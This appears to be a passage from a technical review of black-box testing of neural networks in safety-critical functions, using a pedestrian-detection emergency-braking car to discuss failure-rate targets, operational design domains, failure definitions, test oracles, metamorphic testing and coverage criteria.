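# Black-box testing of neural networks in safety-critical functions: coverage, test generation and the limits of statistical evidence

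## What is tested, and how low a failure rate has to be

In black-box testing, a tester judges a component only by its inputs and outputs. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, and many now do the same with neural networks that detect pedestrians, keep a car in its lane or guide an aircraft to a runway. These functions are safety-critical because a wrong output can contribute to death or injury. The people who release them therefore need to know how often they will fail, and for the most critical functions the tolerable rate is about one failure in a billion hours.

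The running example is a car with a forward-facing camera. A neural network takes each image and outputs whether it contains a pedestrian, and where. If the pedestrian is on a collision course, the car brakes hard without waiting for the driver. All figures for this car are illustrative, but it closely resembles a published system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a network uses the latest camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If it is classified as a pedestrian and passes some further checks, the car brakes at full power.

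### A function learned from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. For a network that processes images, the inputs are pixel values. Each layer of simple units, called neurons, combines the outputs of the layer before it, and the final layer gives the answer. To train the network, developers collect images labelled with the right answers and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the outputs closely match the labels. In most safety work, they then freeze the weights and install the network.

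Nobody writes down what the network should do about a person in a grey coat, half hidden behind a van at dusk. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) contrasts this with hand-written braking software, whose designer decides in advance how the car will respond to each radar and speed reading. Reviewers can check that code against the designer's decisions, but they have no such decisions to check a learned function against. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organisations, write that a learned component's behaviour is determined mainly by data and a classical component's mainly by instructions.

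This undermines code coverage, a standard software testing measure of the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests has run. If a bug sits behind a check for one particular input value, tests that never supply that value never run the buggy line, and the coverage figure shows that some code was not run. This reasoning assumes that inputs that run the same code should either all fail or all succeed, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*.

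A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on a range of networks and found that a single random input reached 100% on most of them. One photograph of an empty road could therefore achieve full code coverage without testing how the network handles pedestrians. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, though later studies have questioned how well it correlates with faults.

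### Why testers work from outside

Neuron coverage is a white-box measure, because computing it requires access to the network's activations. White-box access also helps testers find failures. The DeepXplore tool uses the weights, which a black-box tester doesn't have, to calculate how each change to an input would shift the output, then changes the input in ways that make similar networks disagree. On an ordinary laptop it produced, on average, one failing input per second for each network.

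Testers often have no choice but to treat the network as a black box. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that networks may be proprietary and come from a third party. A carmaker that buys a camera unit, for example, may get only an interface that takes in images and returns boxes around pedestrians. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* that outsourced development and ready-made, pre-trained models are both very common in industry. Even within one company, the people who train the model may not be on the product team.

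Retraining is another reason to use black-box tests. A white-box measurement describes one set of weights, and a supplier may replace those weights every few months. A library of test scenarios with expected outcomes can be reused on the new version, although the old results no longer apply. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat a thorough retraining as a change that can alter the failure rate, like moving the vehicle to another country.

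### Failures, faults and conditions of use

A failure is one wrong output or behaviour, as the testers have defined it for the function. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified two opposite ways the braking function can fail. In the first, the car misses a pedestrian and does not brake. The severity is very high, but the driver can still step on the brake. In the second, called ghost braking, the car makes an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

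Either failure can occur without a malfunction. A network may classify a person as background even though every chip works as designed. The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. A newer one, ISO 21448, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise from the intended function itself, including those that come from the limits of a learned component.

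Delseny and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a failure. In a conventional program, a developer can usually point to the fault, such as a wrong comparison on a particular line. In a neural network, a fault is a weakness spread over the weights, and testers can only infer it from a pattern of failures, such as missing people in dark clothing against a dark hedge. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults by grouping similar misclassified images and counting each group as one fault. This assumes that the images in a group fail for the same reason, but it avoids counting fifty failures on frames of the same pedestrian in front of the same hedge as fifty faults, when they very likely come from one.

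A function's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. SMIRK's is deliberately small: single-lane rural asphalt roads, clear daytime weather, speeds of no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in real use. To build their datasets, Borg and colleagues simulated pedestrians crossing from each side at every combination of four walking speeds, seven angles and ten distances. This grid spans the domain, but it gives a sprint across the road at a sharp angle the same weight as an ordinary crossing.

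Many evaluations skip the profile. Developers usually set aside part of their data and measure accuracy on it, and Lohn notes that this part almost always comes from the same collection as the training images. The resulting failure rate applies to that collection, and roads will differ from it in ways nobody has measured. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, the practitioners mentioned accuracy and its close variants far more often than anything else.

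A failure rate is the probability of failure under stated conditions of use, and it needs a unit. For a function that acts only when needed, the natural unit is the demand. For the braking function, a demand occurs when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver has not reacted, so the rate of missed pedestrians is measured per demand. Ghost braking can happen at any moment of a drive, so its rate is measured per hour. Studies of driverless cars often measure rates per mile.

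Confusing a failure rate per image with a failure rate per demand can produce enormous errors. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted per image, and the camera delivers ten images a second. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the network misses the pedestrian in five successive images. If the misses were independent, this would happen about 1.7 times in a million demands (0.07 multiplied by itself five times). But the images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next much more likely. If the misses always occurred together, the rate would be 7 in 100 demands. The per-image figure alone does not determine where the rate lies between these two values.

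### How low the rate has to be

Safety engineers usually derive a target from the harm they are trying to limit. In the simple form of the calculation that Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, sets out, the frequency of a hazardous event equals the frequency of whatever starts it, multiplied by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. Let the braking function face one demand in every 10,000 hours of driving, and let its makers tolerate one resulting collision in 10 million hours. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the frequency of demands gives the target:

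10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 10⁻⁴ demands per hour = 10⁻³ failures per demand

The function is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 demands. This limit is strict for a single car, but a fleet of a million cars, each driving 400 hours a year, would face 40,000 demands and hit 40 people a year.

The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, using two scales. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the target for a low-demand function, one needed no more than once a year, is a probability of failure per demand. For functions that act more often, or continuously, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

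| Integrity level | Low demand: failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The example car, driven 400 hours a year, meets a demand once in 25 years. Missed pedestrians therefore belong on the low-demand scale, where the target of 10⁻³ is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Ghost braking belongs on the hourly scale. Carmakers have their own levels, A to D, which they assign based on the severity of the harm, the likelihood of the situation and the driver's ability to control it. Lohn lists some kinds of unwanted braking under D, the strictest level, and equates D roughly with 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

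Permitted failure rates are lower still in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties them to the consequence of the failure. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aircraft, a failure condition that could seriously or fatally injure a small number of people should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure condition, with two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, the figure is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to accident statistics. Regulators wanted fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all aircraft systems together, assumed about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, and divided the allowance among them.

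These targets apply to whole functions, so a network need not always meet them alone. If a car brakes only when its radar agrees with the camera, ghost braking can be much rarer than it would be with the network alone, provided the two do not err on the same occasions. The rule for aircraft is stricter in one respect, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. An unaided network whose one wrong output could bring down an aircraft would break this rule even if it had performed extremely well in tests.

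Lohn calculated that a network processing ten images per second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to get fewer than one image wrong in 1,000 hours, which is the loosest failure rate in aviation. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in 100 wrong. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since a single wrong image rarely makes the whole function fail, but the two error rates differ by many orders of magnitude.

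### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some safety engineers object to assigning software a failure rate. Hardware wears out at random, and a factory can count how many valves stick per million hours, but software faults are systematic. They are present from the first day, and the same input in the same state gives the same result each time. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, concludes that directly measuring the probability of a software failure is infeasible and that testing to high confidence would take impracticably long. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, contains a similar warning. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and its alternative is development assurance, a disciplined process for catching mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

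A frozen network can have a failure rate because its inputs are random. It may miss a given image every time, but which pedestrian steps out next, in what coat and what light, is effectively random. The failure rate is the share of demands, weighted by how often they occur, that the network gets wrong. It depends on both the network and the operational profile, so the same network has different rates in Arizona and Norway. On this basis, Zhao and colleagues treat each mile as an independent trial with a constant chance of failure, which they concede only approximates real driving.

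Zhao and colleagues use the established term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements so strict that supporting them with failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. They also observe that most established ways of gaining assurance can't be used for machine learning. A network has no readable logic to review, and its individual weights don't correspond to requirements. The argument for a network's safety therefore has to rely more on evidence from operation than the argument for conventional software does, even though that evidence isn't enough on its own.

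### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Engineers test safety functions to find failures, so that developers can fix the underlying faults, and to estimate how often the functions will fail in use. The SOTIF process separates these aims. In verification, engineers check the function against known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they look for unknown ones and estimate how likely a vehicle is to encounter them.

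Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to find thousands of inputs on which neural networks fail. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Developers can retrain a network on such inputs, which improved accuracy by up to 3%. These failures can't be used to estimate crashes per million miles, because the tool searched for failures instead of sampling the conditions drivers normally meet.

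Suppose a tester of the braking function suspects trouble with pedestrians in dark clothes who step out from behind a parked van at dusk, runs 1,000 simulated cases of exactly that, and records 200 misses. The tests have succeeded in finding failures, but 20% is meaningless as an estimate of the function's failure rate, because that rate depends on how often such pedestrians appear in operation. If the function really does miss one in five of them and they make up one demand in 100, they alone contribute 2 × 10⁻³ to the failure rate, twice the target of 10⁻³. If they make up one demand in 10,000, they contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fiftieth of the target. The 1,000 tests are identical in both cases, and they provide no information about how the function performs in daylight, in rain or with children.

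If the tester had instead drawn 1,000 demands at random from real use, the results would have been direct evidence of the failure rate. But if the dusk scenario makes up one demand in 10,000, the sample would most likely have contained no such case, and the developers would not have learned of anything to fix.

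## Defining the conditions of use, the failure and the verdict

A tester needs a description of real use to draw 1,000 demands from it at random, and a definition of a miss to count the misses. Both have to be settled before the first test. Mistakes in either are hard to spot later, because every test uses the same assumptions.

### Listing the conditions

The list should contain whatever changes what the camera sees or how much time the car has to stop. Suppose the makers of the example car intend the braking function for paved roads at up to 60 km/h, by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night under street lights. A first model might look like this, with illustrative shares:

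| Attribute | Values and their share of demands |
|---|---|
| Light | day 70%, dusk or dawn 10%, lit night 20% |
| Weather | dry 85%, rain 13%, fog 2% |
| Distance at which the pedestrian enters the car's path | over 40 m 50%, 20 to 40 m 35%, under 20 m 15% |
| Occlusion | in full view 75%, partly hidden 20%, steps out from behind an object 5% |
| Clothing | light 45%, dark 55% |
| Pedestrian's speed | standing 10%, walking 80%, running 10% |
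| Car's speed | under 30 km/h 30%, 30 to 50 km/h 50%, over 50 km/h 20% |

These seven attributes give 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 combinations. The next section, on coverage, discusses how many of them a test set should include.

An attribute belongs on the list if the network's failure rate changes with it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a YOLOv12 object detector on road images sorted by weather and light. It found 65% of the people across all the images, 65% on clear days, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but they are enough to show that the detector does much worse in such fog than on clear days, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure.

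How finely to split the conditions is a matter of judgement. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes splitting until the network is about equally likely to fail on every demand within a combination, and concedes that this is hardly possible systematically. The rule also helps to find missing attributes. If the network passes every test of one combination with some pedestrians and fails every test with others, the list lacks an attribute that distinguishes them.

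The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found a gap of this kind. Its standard test dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers also fitted a dummy with reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes, and drove three 2023 car models at it at 25 mph. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 didn't slow for the strips. On the same road, lit to the federally recommended level, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average for a dummy in plain black. The Subaru Forester stopped in all but one trial. A tester working from the table above would have classified the strips as "light" or "dark" and might never have tested them.

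Differences in speed can create a similar gap. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the walkers in the training data. Testing tools can also limit which pedestrians are tested. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's pedestrians from their simulator's catalogue, where every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. They also restricted SMIRK to upright pedestrians and documented this, so a reviewer can see that its tests provide no evidence about someone who has fallen in the road.

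### How often each condition occurs

Wiesbrock uses a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show the effect of testing with the wrong proportions of cats and dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both testers have judged every image correctly. But Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a user there would see an accuracy of 90.7%. Either tester could have got that figure by weighting the results in that ratio.

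Statistics on single attributes are often easy to find. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, suggest weather bureaus for rain and visibility, and sales figures for the colours and shapes of vehicles. Assessing the braking function, however, requires the share of demands that occur under each condition, and weather bureaus record hours. If it rains 13% of the time, the share of demands in rain could be lower than 13% because fewer people are out walking, or higher because drivers notice pedestrians later.

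Estimating how often attributes occur together is harder. If the three attributes were independent, the table would give a pedestrian in dark clothes who steps out from behind a van at dusk a share of 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.00275, or about one demand in 360. But people wear darker clothes in winter, when dusk falls in the evening rush and parked cars line the kerb. If 70% of pedestrians at dusk wear dark clothes and 10% step out from behind something, the share is 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.007, or about one in 140. Both shares are consistent with the table, and the estimated failure rate depends on which one the tester uses.

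Writing down and maintaining 1,458 probabilities by hand is impractical, so in Wiesbrock's method the modeller specifies only the overall share of each value and briefly describes how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm computes the rest. Some dependencies are strict. Suppose it snows on 5% of days and 60% of days are warm. If the two were independent, 3% of all days would be both warm and snowy. The modeller forbids that combination, and the algorithm moves the 3% to cold days, so that it snows on 5 of every 40 cold days and the overall shares of snow and warmth stay the same. Other dependencies are loose. Temperature roughly follows the time of day, so the modeller supplies a curve and a noise setting, and the algorithm keeps the combinations as close to the curve as the known shares and the noise allow.

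The tester then draws test cases from the finished model. Each draw gives a combination such as "dusk, rain, dark clothes, walking", and a program picks exact values within each range. Wiesbrock worked through an example of a railway with tracks, signals, weather and crossing roads, but left pedestrians to the reader because their paths are harder to describe. The example also leaves out dependencies between moving vehicles, such as a car slowing down as it nears the crossing. These omissions would matter more on a city street, where drivers and pedestrians constantly react to each other.

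Manufacturers can check guessed frequencies of light, weather and speed conditions against logs from cars on the road, but the check is only as reliable as the sorting of the logged data into categories. Herd and colleagues simulated a faulty weather classifier by moving some clear-day results into the fog category. Even a small amount of this misclassification made the detector appear noticeably better in fog, because there were so few genuine fog cases.

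Some use will also fall outside the modelled domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a stop-sign detector meant for German roads. A car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. In their example, 0.05% of uses fall outside the domain, which would take up half of the braking function's failure allowance of 10⁻³ before any failure inside the domain is counted.

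### Which event counts as a failure

Developers usually score a detector image by image, comparing each predicted box with the true one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. If the true box around a pedestrian is 50 by 160 pixels and the network draws a box of 50 by 70 around the head and chest, the IoU is 3,500 ÷ 8,000, or 0.44. The detection counts as wrong, although the car would brake for the right person in the right place. Borg and colleagues show a similar case with an IoU of 0.3, where a single stray pixel of the pedestrian had probably stretched the true box. They counted the detection as a false positive, an error that would normally suggest ghost braking.

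Even with the box rule fixed, "miss rate" can be counted per person or per image. The smallest of three detectors in *RAMS* (2026) missed 76% of the pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in its test images, but its miss rate per image was 55%. For the largest detector, the figures were 41% and 20%. We would expect such a gap if an image passes as soon as the detector finds anyone in it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an image is unsafe if the detector misses any person in it, so finding two people out of three would not be enough.

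Such counts also treat all misses alike. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false ones. Its precision (the share of its reports that are right) is 100%, and its recall (the share of real objects it finds) is 56%. The paper's safety score for the scene is zero, because the detector missed a cyclist whom the car could hit.

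Whether a missed detection leads to a collision depends on the software between the network and the brakes. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses, a tracker remembers each detected object and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. A single miss is therefore harmless, but five more after the ninth, 14 in a row, lead to a crash into a stopped car ahead.

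Salay and colleagues turn this into a general method. They define hazardous patterns of errors, and as an illustration of a pattern they use missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images of a drive. The probability of a crash that such a pattern causes is then a product:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and pattern)

The first factor comes from the operational profile. The middle factor depends on the network, and testers have to work it out from image-level results separately for each condition. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from one image to the next. Errors caused by the way an object's surface reflects light persist through the whole sequence. Testers can estimate the last factor by injecting the pattern into simulated drives, or set it to 1 to be safe.

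A car can also hit a pedestrian whom the network detects too late. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with full braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres to stop. If it starts braking 8 metres away, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car covers the missing 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, or three images at ten images a second.

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 demands of 20 images each, with these illustrative results:

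| Definition of failure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the pedestrian in an image | 1,400 of 20,000 images | 7% |
| The network never detects the pedestrian | 2 of 1,000 demands | 0.2% |
| The car brakes too late to stop, or not at all | 11 of 1,000 demands | 1.1% |

The first result just meets SMIRK's limit of 7% per image. The second is twice the target of 10⁻³ per demand, and the third is 11 times the target. The target limits collisions, so it applies to the third definition.

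The definition also determines what the tester has to build. Shuffled photographs are enough to test for missed images, but testing for missed pedestrians requires sequences. SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Late braking can only be measured with a moving car, real or simulated, because braking changes the images the camera records next.

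If someone steps out 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no detector can prevent the collision, and Borg and colleagues ask only that the car reduce its speed. A tester could count a failure only when the car brakes noticeably later than it would with a perfect detector. Kläs and colleagues count a missed stop sign as a safety-related failure only if the component did not mark its output as doubtful, because the rest of the system can respond to a warning by slowing down. A component that marked everything as doubtful would never fail under this definition, so the number of warnings needs its own limit.

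An average failure rate can also hide a higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the system passes. Yet it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately.

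### Deciding whether an output was right

Under any of these definitions, testers need a way to determine whether a pedestrian was there. This is called a test oracle. The tester of a payroll program can work out the right answer from the pay rules, but no such rules exist for recognising a pedestrian. A tester with 100,000 unlabelled road images therefore has no easy way to check the outputs. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

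Testers can pay people to label the images, but this is slow, and the errors are not spread evenly. Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard to label are commonly also the ones a model gets wrong. If the annotator and the network both overlook a person in a grey coat in fog, the test records a success, and the measured failure rate comes out too low. Testers can estimate the number of label errors by having two people label the same images independently and counting the disagreements, though this won't reveal errors that both of them make. Other images have no obvious right answer, such as a person on a poster or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. Testers should write rules for these before seeing the network's outputs, or they will be tempted to settle doubtful cases in the network's favour.

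In a simulator the right answer comes with the image, because the program put the pedestrian there. Borg and colleagues also used the simulator to judge braking. They repeated their scenarios with speeds, distances and other values randomly altered by up to 10%, and still needed no human judgement, because the simulator could establish whether the car would have hit the pedestrian without braking. The drawback is that a simulator's labels include parts of a person that no human annotator would notice, such as a stray pixel. A tester who doesn't look at the failing images will blame the network for missing them.

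Differential testing does not require the tester to know the right answer. The tester gives the same input to two or more systems that do the same job, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore relies on this, and a black-box tester can do the same with units from two suppliers, or with the old and new versions of one unit. The method cannot detect errors that all the systems share. Suppose two detectors each miss 70 of 1,000 pedestrians, and 35 of those are the same people. The detectors disagree on 70 pedestrians, which reveals 35 misses by each, but the test does not flag the 35 that both miss. Detectors trained on the same public images will probably share more misses.

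### Adding rain to an image

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. An early tool, DeepTest, altered the light and weather in road images and looked for erratic steering. According to *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), DeepRoad, a later tool that used a generative network to make the weather more realistic, detected more inconsistent steering than DeepTest.

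For the braking function, a useful relation is that a pedestrian detected in an image should still be detected in the same place after the tester adds rain. *TigAug* (2025) applies a relation like this to traffic lights. If the network draws a box of 40 by 100 pixels around a pedestrian in a dry image and the same box three pixels further right in light rain, it violates a relation that requires identical outputs. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring equality produces many false alarms from such small shifts. With an IoU threshold of 0.5 the relation holds, because the boxes share 3,700 of the 4,300 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.86. If the box in a second image disappears in light rain although the pedestrian is still plainly visible, the tester has found a real failure without a label.

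In a third image, the pedestrian is 60 metres away and 15 pixels tall, and the tester adds a downpour. The rain streaks cover the pedestrian, the network's box disappears, and the test reports a failure. This is a false alarm, because a person couldn't find the pedestrian in the rainy image either, and at 50 km/h the car still has 48 metres before it must brake. Another kind of false alarm occurs when the network mistakes a post for a person in the dry image and then correctly reports nothing in the rain. The relation fails because of the error in the dry image.

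False alarms like the downpour one cluster at the heaviest rain settings, so a tester can spot them by plotting the share of violations against the amount of rain and having people check a sample of the violating images. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) limits the changes to those inside the operational design domain and sets tolerances for the outputs. This limit on changes would rule out rain entirely for SMIRK, which is meant only for clear weather. But if the example car's makers allow its use in downpours, the tester can't dismiss the third image just because people fail it too. A closer pedestrian might be equally hard to see, and the makers may have to shrink the domain.

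Some metamorphic relations are wrong as written. A list that ChatGPT generated for *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) includes the rule that a detector should still find partially occluded objects, which is unreasonable if only one shoe of a pedestrian is visible. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses the relation that a car should slow down when day changes to night, but a car already travelling at 10 km/h has little reason to. For *AutoMT* (2025), which automatically derives relations from traffic rules, three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule.

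Imperfect relations can still help find failures, since a person can review the violations. A pass is weaker evidence than a violation. If the network misses the pedestrian in the dry image, the rain relation has nothing to check, and the test passes. Wiesbrock also objects that metamorphic testing relies on the quality of the training data and therefore cannot detect a bias in it. Testers can largely avoid this problem by collecting their own starting images. Wiesbrock's second objection is harder to answer. The method multiplies test cases without regard to how often they occur, so the share of rainy copies that violate the relation is not a failure rate in rain.

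## Measuring how well a test set covers the conditions of use

The example car's makers described its conditions of use with seven attributes, which give 1,458 combinations. Suppose their tester has collected 1,000 test cases from road recordings, simulated drives and rainy copies of dry images. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what the tests must exercise, so the tester can report the percentage of the list they exercised. A diversity metric instead gives a single number for how different the inputs are from one another. Most of these measures use only the inputs, so the tester can compute them before running the network.

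Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure needs three properties. Adding a test must never lower it, the order of the tests must not matter, and it must have a known maximum, so that testers can set a goal and know when to stop. They were criticising a white-box measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary, which can fall when tests are added. In their example, two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Two more tests, at +5 and −5, lower the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises the network at least as thoroughly. Adding tests can't lower the percentage of a fixed list of conditions that a test set covers.

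### Combinations of attributes

Running each of the 1,458 combinations once is feasible in a simulator, where it takes about a day at a minute per drive, but far too slow on a test track. Adding ten attributes with three values each would raise the number of combinations to 86 million.

In combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software engineering, the tester covers every pair of values, or every triple, instead of every full combination. One test covers many pairs. For example, a drive at dusk, in rain, towards a pedestrian in dark clothes covers dusk with rain, dusk with dark clothes, and rain with dark clothes. With seven attributes, each drive covers 21 pairs. The total number of combinations of t values to cover is C(k,t) × vᵗ for k attributes with v values each, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. Six attributes with four values each have 15 ×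 16 = 240 pairs.

| | Example car (six attributes of three values, one of two) | Six attributes of four values |
|---|---|---|
| Full combinations | 1,458 | 4,096 |
| Triples | 810 | 1,280 |
| Pairs | 171 | 240 |
| Lower limit on tests for all triples | 27 | 64 |
| Lower limit on tests for all pairs | 9 | 16 |

At least 16 tests are needed because any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and a test contains only one of them. For six attributes, 16 tests are too few. If they covered every pair of values, each pair would occur exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one attribute. But each value would occur in four tests, which gives six pairs of tests that agree on that value, 24 per attribute and 144 for all six attributes. Sixteen tests form only 120 pairs, so some pairs would have to agree on more than one attribute. The smallest known set has 19 tests. For the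 example car, 12 are enough.

Running 12 tests for 1,458 combinations is efficient if failures depend on two conditions at a time. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives the usual justification, that most software failures come from interactions between only a few parameters. The evidence for this comes largely from conventional programs, and nobody has established how many attributes typically combine to make a pedestrian detector fail. The example car's suspected weakness, a pedestrian in dark clothes who steps out from behind a van at dusk, involves three conditions. Light, clothing and occlusion have 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and 12 tests can include at most 12 of them.

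Full coverage of all 1,458 combinations means only that each was tested at least once. If the network misses one in five pedestrians in the dusk scenario, a single test of that scenario will pass four times out of five, and the tester would need 14 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Coverage also counts every combination equally, however rare, which is one reason why full coverage doesn't give a failure rate. If the attributes were independent, the most common combination (a walker in dark clothes, in full view, on a dry day, and so on) would make up about 5% of demands, and the rarest about one in 7 million.

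The percentage depends on how the tester defines the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions about images, provides an example. Suppose a tester alters images in four ways at five strengths each, and does the same with the questions. If "image variant" and "question variant" are two attributes with 20 values each, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If the kind and strength of each change are separate attributes, 25 tests might be enough. Both test sets would have 100% pair coverage, but the second would include at most 25 of the 400 combinations of an altered image and an altered question.

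The tester has to remove impossible combinations from the list, or coverage can never reach 100%. In the example, a pedestrian standing still cannot also be stepping out from behind an object. Removing that pair leaves 170 pairs and 1,296 full combinations.

### Features learned by a generative model

A tester can have an algorithm derive attributes from images instead of listing them by hand. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from that list. For the reconstruction to be good, the list has to retain the features that vary most. For street scenes, one number might represent brightness and another the size of the nearest person.

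Byun and colleagues, in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), treat these lists of numbers as a compact model of the input space and measure coverage on them. They divide the range of each number into k sections, so m numbers give kᵐ cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test image. With eight numbers and four sections each, there are 65,536 cells, so 10,000 images can cover at most about 15% of them.

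Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's input distribution coverage (2023) makes this more practical. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the method filters out images unlike the training data, drops the numbers that carry only noise, and counts combinations of a few of the remaining numbers at a time. With eight numbers, each divided into four sections, there are 28 × 16 = 448 pairs. Full coverage means the test images include every feasible pairing of learned features.

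The method needs an autoencoder trained on images that represent the conditions of use. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a tool that runs many coverage measures through one interface, requires the user to supply a trained autoencoder. Researchers normally train it on the same images as the network under test. A carmaker that bought its camera unit doesn't have those images and would have to use its own. Coverage of 100% would then mean that the tests span the variety in the carmaker's collection.

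*TEASMA* (2023) identifies two further limits. There is no method for identifying which features the numbers represent, so the user has to choose how many there should be. The criterion also applies only to images that resemble the autoencoder's training data. If the training images contain no reflective strips like those on the IIHS dummy, the filter may discard a picture of the dummy, and the coverage figure will not show the gap.

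A gap in learned features is also hard to interpret. A tester who learns that the test set has no input with a high third number and a low seventh doesn't know what scene to add, as they would if the missing case were "fog with a running pedestrian". The autoencoder's second network can help by turning the missing values into an image, and some test generation methods rely on this.

### Geometric diversity

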